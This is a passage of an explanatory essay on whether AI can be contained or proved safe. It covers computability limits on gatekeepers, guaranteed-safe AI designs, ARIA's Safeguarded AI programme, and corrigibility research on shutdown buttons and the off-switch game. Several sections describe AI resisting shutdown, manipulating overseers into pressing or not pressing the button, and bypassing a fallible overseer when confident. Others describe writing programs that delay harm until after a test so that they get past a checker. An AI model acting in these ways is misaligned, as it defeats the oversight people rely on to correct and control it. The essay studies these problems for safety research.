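Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this. They compare containment with checking source code, which is also impossible in general, though programmers do it every day with approximate methods. They write that, in the best case, people must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people use their phones anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues say it is "not obvious" whether superintelligence would allow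 the same practical confidence, and computability theory cannot answer the question.

A checker can err by passing a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one. The theorem shows that a checker that always answers must make some mistakes, but these can all be refusals of harmless programs. A checker with a positive error rate can therefore still block every harmful program.

### What finite evidence can settle

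Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out in much more detail what a guard can and cannot do. In his setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper has a list of permitted programs and a list of forbidden ones, and every entry must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For instance, the certificate that a program breaks into a safe could be the number of steps it takes to do so, since anyone can run the program for that many steps and check.

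He considers three rules, and asks whether certificates could exist for every program that breaks each rule and for every program that keeps it.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos you received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

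If a program opens the safe, anyone who watches for long enough will see it happen. But a year of watching can't prove that the program will never open the safe, because it might do so in the next second. The secrecy rule is harder to check. One copy of the report may stop where the other continues, and nobody can always tell whether the silent program has finished or is only slow. Nor can anyone always confirm whether the third rule has been kept or broken, since a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

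The general result is that evidence can confirm a kind of visible behaviour only if a finite record can establish it regardless of what the program does later. This helps in writing rules that can be checked. A finite record can show that a program obeyed the rule "Publish a signed statement before acting", but it can't confirm obedience to "Never leak anything", because the program could still leak something later.

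Pérez-Acle's best example is a program of a few lines that checks whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5. If it finds one that isn't, it opens the safe. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture remains unproved. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, which took it past the number two million, and the safe stayed shut. The same test caught a similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, when it opened the safe at step 1,001.

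Mathematicians still regarded Goldbach's conjecture as open in late November 2026, when *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？* (韩, 2026) quoted the mathematician Wenqiang Xu as saying that the new AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might bring them closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture. By then the AI model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which the two numbers need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (新智元, *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, 2026). For example, 8 qualifies because it is 2 × 2 × 2. If someone rewrote Pérez-Acle's program to open the safe only when this weaker version fails, a gatekeeper could now certify the program, which was impossible a few months earlier. What a gatekeeper can certify depends on what people or their machines have proved, and the theorems do not identify any program whose safety must stay unknown forever.

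No fixed set of safety rules will ever be complete. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. So a reliable rulebook never certifies it, the search never ends, and the safe stays shut, which makes the program safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking procedure. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can see from this argument that the program is safe and add it to the rulebook, but the extended rulebook then misses a different safe program.

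### Deadlines and random programs

Real computers have finite memory, and people can switch them off after an hour. A time limit makes the question decidable, because we can find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour by running it for an hour somewhere with no real safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict on that program that arrives well before the deadline is wrong. He tested eight checkers against programs built this way, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program for the whole period was right every time. The others, including one that simulated half of it, were wrong every time.

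Assuming finite memory does not help either. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states, so 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. An always-correct checker for such machines can need a number of steps that grows like 2<sup>*m*</sup>.

A gatekeeper checking random programs would rarely meet such programs, because random programs that do harm nearly always do it early. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that watched each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length but 30.2% at the longest. Watching for 32 steps reduced the share missed at the longest length to 0.2%. At 64 steps the test missed two programs in the whole collection, and at 128 or more it missed none.

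However long he ran the test for the secrecy rule, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that obeyed the rule, depending on program length. These programs produced the same endless report for both memos but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one copy was longer than the other.

He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about a superintelligence, whose programs would not be random. If it wanted to get past the gatekeeper, it could deliberately write one of the rare programs that are hard to check. The program would only have to delay the harm until after the test.

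Against such a system it is better not to rely on a test of that sort at all. Pérez-Acle's last theorem describes what a gatekeeper can guarantee even against hostile programs. Let *P* be the set of all programs that obey the rule, and *O* the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to let in, perhaps because somebody needs them. The gatekeeper has to admit a set *A* such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

*A* must include everything on the obligatory list and nothing that breaks the rule, but it need not include every safe program. If some set *A* with a reliable membership test fits between *O* and *P*, the gatekeeper can do its job perfectly. A simple example is the set of programs that load a number and return it, which anyone can recognise from the code. A more useful example is the set of small extension programs accepted by the verifier in the Linux operating system, which admits only those it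 can prove safe. With "proof-carrying code", whoever submits a program must attach a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof.

A gatekeeper can also block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, without predicting whether it will. This works against the Goldbach program whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, provided that the program cannot get around the gatekeeper.

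Refusing doubtful programs can also exclude safe ones, and how many depends on the rule and the checker. Pérez-Acle's reliable methods certified as safe 98.2% of all programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. A much cruder rule, which admitted only models with no forbidden operation, let through 71.9% of the safe three-state models but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. Nobody has a comparable figure for the programs that a superintelligence would try to run.

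### Systems that rewrite themselves

Yampolskiy's hardest case was a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. Gumbau Mezquita tries to prove that nobody can certify such a system as permanently safe. He represents self-modification as a rule, Φ, that turns each program into its successor, and argues that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its safety status will survive the next rewrite. The proof assumes that a successor's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour, that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers anything is unsafe, as is its successor. Under these assumptions, keeping the same safety status through the next rewrite is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

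The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion from it. He says that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified, and that such a system is no longer general AI but narrow AI.

A small counterexample shows that this doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it always answers and never answers 7, and let each rewrite add 2 to every answer. A program that always answers 5 is safe now and unsafe after one rewrite, and a program that never answers still never answers, so all the conditions of the theorem hold. Therefore no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its safety status will survive the next rewrite. But the program that always answers 0 is provably safe through every rewrite, because its successors answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on, and these answers are all even. This program is not intelligent, and it refutes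 only the claim that endless change by itself makes a permanent certificate impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita says that his theorem does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that it may no longer apply if designers restrict the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes. He regards this restriction as giving up part of the system's generality. That may be so, but a machine could lose a good deal of generality and still be very capable.

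He then considers whether one AI could supervise another, with a third supervising the second. He argues that each supervisor must be either weaker than the system below it or about as powerful. A weaker supervisor sees only a limited sample of behaviour, and a system can behave perfectly on that sample and badly elsewhere. For example, an examiner might add one new test question after every rewrite, while each new version of the system answers all the questions so far correctly and every other question harmfully. The system would score 100% at every stage and still be dangerous. A supervisor as powerful as the system would itself be a self-modifying AGI that needed supervision, so however many supervisors are added, the top one remains uncertified.

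The examiner's story is a good warning about testing and needs no deep mathematics, but it applies to a supervisor that judges only by samples of behaviour. A supervisor that reads the code can sometimes rule out a whole class of misbehaviour, as the Linux verifier does. The argument against powerful supervisors assumes that they rewrite themselves, which a supervisor doesn't have to do. With proof-carrying code, the powerful system does the hard part, finding the proof, and a small fixed program that people understand can check it. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system could then not carry out legitimate actions whose proofs are too complex. That again makes the system less useful but not less safe. Supervisors also face practical limits because checking takes effort, and these would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

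### From every program to some program

All these theorems show that no procedure can be right about every program in some infinite collection. They leave open whether people can know that at least one capable program is safe.

Strictly speaking, a single yes-or-no question about one system can't be undecidable. If the question is whether a particular machine will ever open a particular safe, one of two very short programs, "print yes" and "print no", answers it correctly. People may not know which program is right, just as they don't know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but no theorem about all programs implies that they can't find out. Writers nevertheless often apply the word "undecidable" to a single system. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that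 any sufficiently expressive AI system will show "undecidable and irreducible behavior", and that powerful models will therefore be unpredictable. But an expressive programming language can express predictable programs as well as unpredictable ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues similarly infer too much from Rice's theorem when they suggest that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived. The theorem makes it undecidable whether a program displays superintelligence, but it also makes it undecidable whether a program plays chess well, and people still noticed when machines began to do so.

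Melo and colleagues use this distinction to propose a way of building safe AI. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but emphasize that this limit concerns arbitrary AIs. Designers could start from a finite set of parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways proved to preserve safety. Every system they build this way is then safe by construction, and they can build an unlimited number of them.

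Melo and colleagues also require that the machine always halt. A standard neural network already does, since it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. Language models stop too, because their operators cut them off after a set number of steps. But an agent built by running a model in an open-ended loop may never halt. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

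Suppose also that people have a "judge", a program that correctly decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They could then add a filter to any model that halts, which would pass on each output the judge accepts and replace any other with a harmless output that the judge accepts. The combined system would never produce an unacceptable output, even if the model inside were hostile and nobody understood it. This proves the existence claim, provided there is such a judge. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, most of the remaining difficulty is in building one. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also miss a plan that spreads its harm over many innocent-looking outputs.

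Halting matters less than the title of their paper suggests. A program can launch a missile and then halt, while a thermostat can run forever without doing harm. Melo and colleagues admit that forcing a machine to halt makes its alignment decidable but does not make it aligned. A decidable problem can also be impractical to solve. They give 2<sup>80</sup> as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to check that many. They also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward, so that the system prefers to stop. This is much weaker than a counter, because it works only if the system pursues the objective its designers gave it, and whether it does is the question they set out to answer.

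Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite, halting machines do not escape the problem. He grants that people can in principle check any one fixed, finite system case by case. But a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite configurations, and a self-modifying AGI might turn into any of them. He adds that even one finite system can be too big to check. Chess has only about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, and each has a best move, but no computer could work through them all.

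The objection about required resources is serious for checking every case in advance, but much weaker against the filter, which judges only the outputs the system actually produces. The point about all finite configurations doesn't refute Melo and colleagues, who want to build members of a chosen family and don't need to certify every possible machine. Gumbau Mezquita is right, though, that a system's certificate is worthless if the system can rewrite itself into something outside that family. Designers could respond by keeping the filter and the counter where the system cannot rewrite them. Whether they could do that against a superintelligence depends on hardware, security and the system's motives, which are outside the scope of computability theory.

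### What a gatekeeper has to give up

The valid part of the argument establishes a limit on vetting. Suppose a gatekeeper must judge any program written in a general-purpose language, with no limit on how long the program may run. If the gatekeeper always reaches a verdict and never admits a harmful program, it must refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it may postpone some verdicts forever, it will instead keep infinitely many harmless programs waiting. If the programs' running time is limited, a gatekeeper that admits every harmless program and no harmful ones must sometimes work for about as long as the program would have run.

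This limit matters to an inspector who must approve or reject a finished system that was not designed for inspection. It matters at least as much to anyone who lets an AI write and run its own code, since every new program is a new case and a hostile author can deliberately write programs that the checker cannot decide. These theorems do not prevent either of them from staying safe by refusing whatever they cannot certify. A designer is less affected because she can choose a system that is easy to check and never has to judge the rest.

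Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it would help much to build only programs that can be proved safe. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, a general-purpose language and the whole state of the world as its input. They could be right that any system people can certify will be too weak to be worth building, but this is a judgement about engineering that they do not prove. Some useful programs are already certified, such as the extensions that Linux accepts. Settling the question for superintelligence would take either a powerful design with a proof that it is safe, or an argument that powerful systems cannot be proved safe. That argument must not apply equally to a laptop.

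## Can a system be designed so that its safety can be proved?

Some researchers are trying to design powerful systems that come with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only such designs can guarantee control of AGI. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They therefore propose surrounding AI with software and hardware that act only when given a proof that the action is allowed.

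Like the designer in the last section, Omohundro answers the halting problem by saying that nobody has to verify arbitrary software if people write software to be verifiable. The plan is to let neural networks discover useful algorithms, turn those algorithms into ordinary code that carries a proof, and build chips that run only such code. The finished programs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he calls a toy example. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and his group proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training.

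Physical machines would run similar checks. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenarios, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and then spread it with drones. The design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could fail at any stage.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

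A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. A checker tests each statement in order and rejects the proof at the first one that fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, just as anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,633 without trusting the person who found them.

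*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for people to read themselves. People could therefore accept proofs written by a hostile AI, but they would still have to trust the checker, the hardware it runs on and the axioms. They would also have to be sure that the theorem is the one they wanted, since the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

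### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, give the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of designs with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
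- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In simplified form, let *π* be the AI system, *S* the specification and *M* the set of world models that people consider possible. The verifier has to show that

*P<sub>m</sub>*(*π* violates *S*) ≤ *ε* for every *m* in *M*.

This is a guarantee if *ε* is zero and a risk bound otherwise. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output instead of the system that produced it.

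The guarantee depends on *M* containing a model close enough to the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if it might not, small risks add up, as they do over repeated rewrites. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *q* at each step, even a perfect proof supports only a probability of at least (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> that the system will obey the specification for *n* steps. If *q* is one in a million and a step lasts one second, that is about 92% for the first day, but only 7% for the first 30 days. The system might do much better, since an error in the model need not lead to harm, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

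### A water tank and a water supply

For a simple controller, people can write out the whole proof. Suppose the water level in a tank, *h*, must stay between 20 and 100 centimetres. Once a minute the controller reads the level, and if it is below 60 it runs the pump for the next minute. The world model is

*h*′ = *h* + *u* − *d*,

where *h*′ is the level a minute later, *u* is 5 if the pump runs and 0 if it doesn't, and *d* is the amount people draw off, which can be anything from 0 to 3. The specification is 20 ≤ *h* ≤ 100 at every reading. A short argument shows that this will hold for ever:

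1. The tank starts at 60, which is between 57 and 65.
2. If the level is at least 57 but below 60, the pump runs. The next level is at least 57 + 5 − 3 = 59 and below 60 + 5 = 65.
3. If the level is between 60 and 65, the pump rests. The next level is at least 60 − 3 = 57 and at most 65.
4. So a level between 57 and 65 always leads to another one between 57 and 65, and the tank never comes near its limits.

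The range from 57 to 65 is the certificate. More complicated controllers need more complicated certificates, such as the "barrier functions" that Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) mentions, but the AI and the checker divide the work in the same way.

Even here, the theorem is about a model of the tank. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 10 centimetres a minute, it will run dry even though the theorem remains true. But the engineers know which assumption failed, and they can install a monitor that closes a valve whenever *d* exceeds 3. Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to have monitors of this kind, with a backup system ready to take over.

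Suppose an AI system proposes treating a city's water with a cheaper disinfectant, and the city wants a proof that the plan will not harm people. The specification has to define harm, including whether it covers a bad taste or an allergic reaction in one person in ten million. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This takes account of harm that the old disinfectant was already causing, but it doesn't determine which outcomes are harmful.

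The city could use a substitute that is much easier to state, such as keeping ten known toxins below their legal limits. But an AI searching for the cheapest treatment may well find one that produces an eleventh toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people make it a target.

The world model is a bigger problem. It would have to cover how the chemical reacts with old pipes, how decades of exposure affect a million different bodies, and what people drink if they dislike the taste. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model human behaviour as a set of possibilities without predicting which will happen, just as the tank model allows any *d* from 0 to 3. This works for showers, but a set that includes everything people might do with a new chemical would include drinking the concentrate, and no plan would pass.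 Someone would have to leave some behaviours out of the set and justify leaving them out.

The city could instead permit only disinfectants it has already approved. A machine can easily check that rule without a definition of harm, but the rule also excludes the new disinfectant the city wanted from the AI.

### What people have verified so far

Verified software exists and works well. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. But verification takes a lot of work. The best-known example, the operating system core seL4, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). CompCert, a verified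 compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

Neural networks are much harder to verify. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is "wildly larger" than anything verification tools can usefully handle. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned and undated survey, puts the limit at about a million neurons in special cases. The properties these tools check are also modest. A typical one is that a small change to an image will not change a classifier's answer, though that answer may be wrong.

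AI has begun to reduce the work of verifying ordinary code. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That specification is short and clear, but it is incomplete, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

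ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest test of these ideas described here. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a verified "gatekeeper". It has since narrowed both aims. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand because its director at the time, David Dalrymple, expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary skills soon anyway. It then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

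According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's latest step is to fund eight projects, with £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, work would run until November 2027 in eight-week cycles, each including a week of attacks by an independent team. ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world. But the programme has moved to the area where a world model is easiest to build, since attacks that consist only of "sending bits through wires" depend on code and hardware that people designed. ARIA estimates that such attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. Most of the rest involves methods such as tricking employees, which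 a proof about code doesn't prevent.

### Can the physical world go into a theorem?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the advocates have badly underestimated this difficulty. His best example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification on its landing software before it reached Mars in 2021. They proved that the software was free of certain internal bugs, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of it.

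Dickson is harsher about the claim that a DNA synthesiser could prove its products safe. The most advanced cell simulation he found, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its damage. Modelling a particular body also requires data about that body, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson also asks how a buyer who had a proof would know that the machine matches the proof's description, with no hidden wiring or manufacturing defects.

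A commenter on the essay called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other things, synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That is a fair defence of the narrower proposal, since a machine can check a sequence against a list just as it can check a water level against a limit. A newly invented virus will not be on the list, however. The defence is weaker for Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote that design programs should produce only what is "provably safe for humans".

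In the discussion below Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events, and that engineers have formal models built on them. Other readers disputed how far this helps, since nobody derives the details of how water freezes from particle physics without looking at ice. Omohundro was more persuasive when he limited the goal, saying he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure against AI attacks, not on proving that a system like a human brain would always act safely. One reader objected that a hostile AGI could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge", and said that his designs for a lasting peace require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

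In response to the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a model good enough for one dangerous plan to succeed may not be good enough to rule out every serious harm.

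They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. Both are right. The tank's engineers could not prove that *d* would stay below 3, but because they had written the number down, they knew what to monitor. The disinfectant plan rests on so many assumptions that nobody could list or monitor them all.

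In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof of safety might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Such revisions are far less common than burst pipes or misjudged chemicals, so this risk seems minor compared with the others.

### What AI theorem provers change

Proofs have become much easier to produce since Dickson wrote. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reports that in May 2026 a DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote full proofs for the checker Lean. In June, according to *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, OpenAI's model Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, with a person steering it, to formalise a counterexample to another of Erdős's conjectures. At the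 CompCert team's rate, that would have taken about 70 person-years. Lines of proof are a crude measure, and some of Sol's were "horrible", but the difference is very large. In October, Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reported an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable in general to find approximate answers even slightly better than those the standard methods give.

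Omohundro reported experts' forecasts that AI would reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and he expected this to "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about proving has come true. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but he thought it would provide major help with modelling and specification only once superintelligence arrived, which would be too late.

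The mathematical successes do little to answer that doubt, because mathematicians had already stated the problems. They had agreed for more than twenty years on what the Unique Games Conjecture says, and since it concerns abstract objects, no measurement could show that it described them wrongly. The city has no agreed statement of "this plan will not harm people" to give to a prover. Even for the tank, a better prover would only find the certificate faster, and someone would still have to inspect the pipes to learn whether *d* might exceed 3.

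AI can also help write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it propose specifications, criticise them, and produce cases where two candidates give different results. This should be very useful, since people often recognise a wrong result more easily than they write a correct definition. But people would have to trust the AI in a way they don't when it writes proofs. The checker catches a hostile AI that cheats in a proof, but if the AI leaves the eleventh toxin out of a specification, the checker accepts the resulting proof, because no small program can compare a specification with what people meant. Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and says that the benefit people get from AI will still depend on how aligned and reliable it is.

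For now, proofs are most promising for the parts around an AI system, where the specification is short and people designed most of what the proof has to model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI chips with a provable time limit or a remote off switch. Verification could also help with the filter from the last section, which was useful only if the AI could not rewrite it. A verified operating system might guarantee that no message leaves the machine except through the filter, provided that the hardware behaves as modelled. But attackers have already broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware. The proof would also cover only the route a message takes, not what somebody does after reading it.

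## Can an agent be built that accepts correction and shutdown?

Filters, restricted chips and off switches are all more dependable if the AI behind them has no reason to defeat them. Research on corrigibility tries to build agents like that. It may seem that there is nothing to do, since a machine has no survival instinct unless somebody programs one. But a robot that only wants to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of their number: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any other goal gives the same reason. ("Wants" means here only that the robot acts as though it wanted the coffee.)

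Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument covers only one goal at a time. A robot that wants to fetch coffee and also wants to respect its owner's wishes may have more reason to stop than to carry on. He is right, so the argument shows only that agents will resist shutdown unless they have a stronger reason not to. The difficulty is specifying that stronger reason.

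*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why two obvious ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown fail. The first is to penalise it for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain by staying on, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. If its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what produces that, it may study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it was never uncertain about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

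### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues study the problem in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The utility function *U<sub>N</sub>* scores its normal work, and *U<sub>S</sub>* rewards it for shutting down after a press. The agent should shut down if the programmers press the button, and should neither prevent the press nor cause it. Any agents it builds should also shut down after a press. If the programmers don't press the button, the agent should do its normal work well.

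The size of the shutdown reward affects whether the agent interferes with the shutdown button. Suppose normal work is worth 100 to the agent, the programmers are 50% likely to press the button, and jamming it lowers the agent's payoff by 5. If shutting down earns the agent 10, leaving the button alone is worth 55 on average and jamming it is worth 95. If shutting down earns it 1,000, leaving the button alone is worth 550 on average, but getting the programmers to press it is worth 1,000, so the agent might do something alarming on purpose. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless recommend building AI that wants to be shut down, because it would turn itself off if it ever escaped control. They consider the incentive to manipulate people less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

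A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Utility indifference, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two sides equal by adding a correction to the shutdown reward. For each first action *a*, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U<sub>N</sub>* | no press, *a*] − E[*U<sub>S</sub>* | press, *a*],

where E stands for the average the agent expects. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it does shut down after a press, and that it won't pay anything merely to change the chance of one. Before the press, it behaves exactly like an agent that is sure nobody will ever press.

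That last property causes two failures. First, if the agent writes software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them obey the button, because it plans as if the button didn't matter. Second, it has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction then credits the agent with 10 in either case, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead do damage after every disappointment so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure, but they saw the first as central to the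 technique.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a reason to want the switch to work. Their robot tries to do what is best for its owner but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, and it can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Acting is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. If the owner always decides correctly, she permits the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth

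E[max(*U*, 0)].

The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the owner's decision gives the robot information about what she wants.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the owner makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The second column repeats the calculations for a robot that is 95% sure the action is good.

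| | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for one who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs, a robot that is more than about 89% sure its action is good expects to do better by ignoring the fallible overseer than by waiting. Ignoring the overseer can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But a robot reasons the same way when its confidence is mistaken. If the true odds are 60 to 40 and a faulty model makes the robot 95% sure, it bypasses its owner expecting a payoff of 8.5 and gets −2 on average. Wrong beliefs can therefore remove the robot's reason to leave the off switch alone when the switch is most needed.

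Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but then it does less useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice still depends on what it believes and how well it expects people to choose.

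### Three theorems about useful agents

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which agents will tamper with their button, without assuming that they maximise a utility function. In his first theorem an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice changes only the chance of a press. He assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
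- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- It doesn't mind probability shifting between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- If it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, then it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers.

Such an agent reliably tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and to get the button pressed if it prefers to be off.

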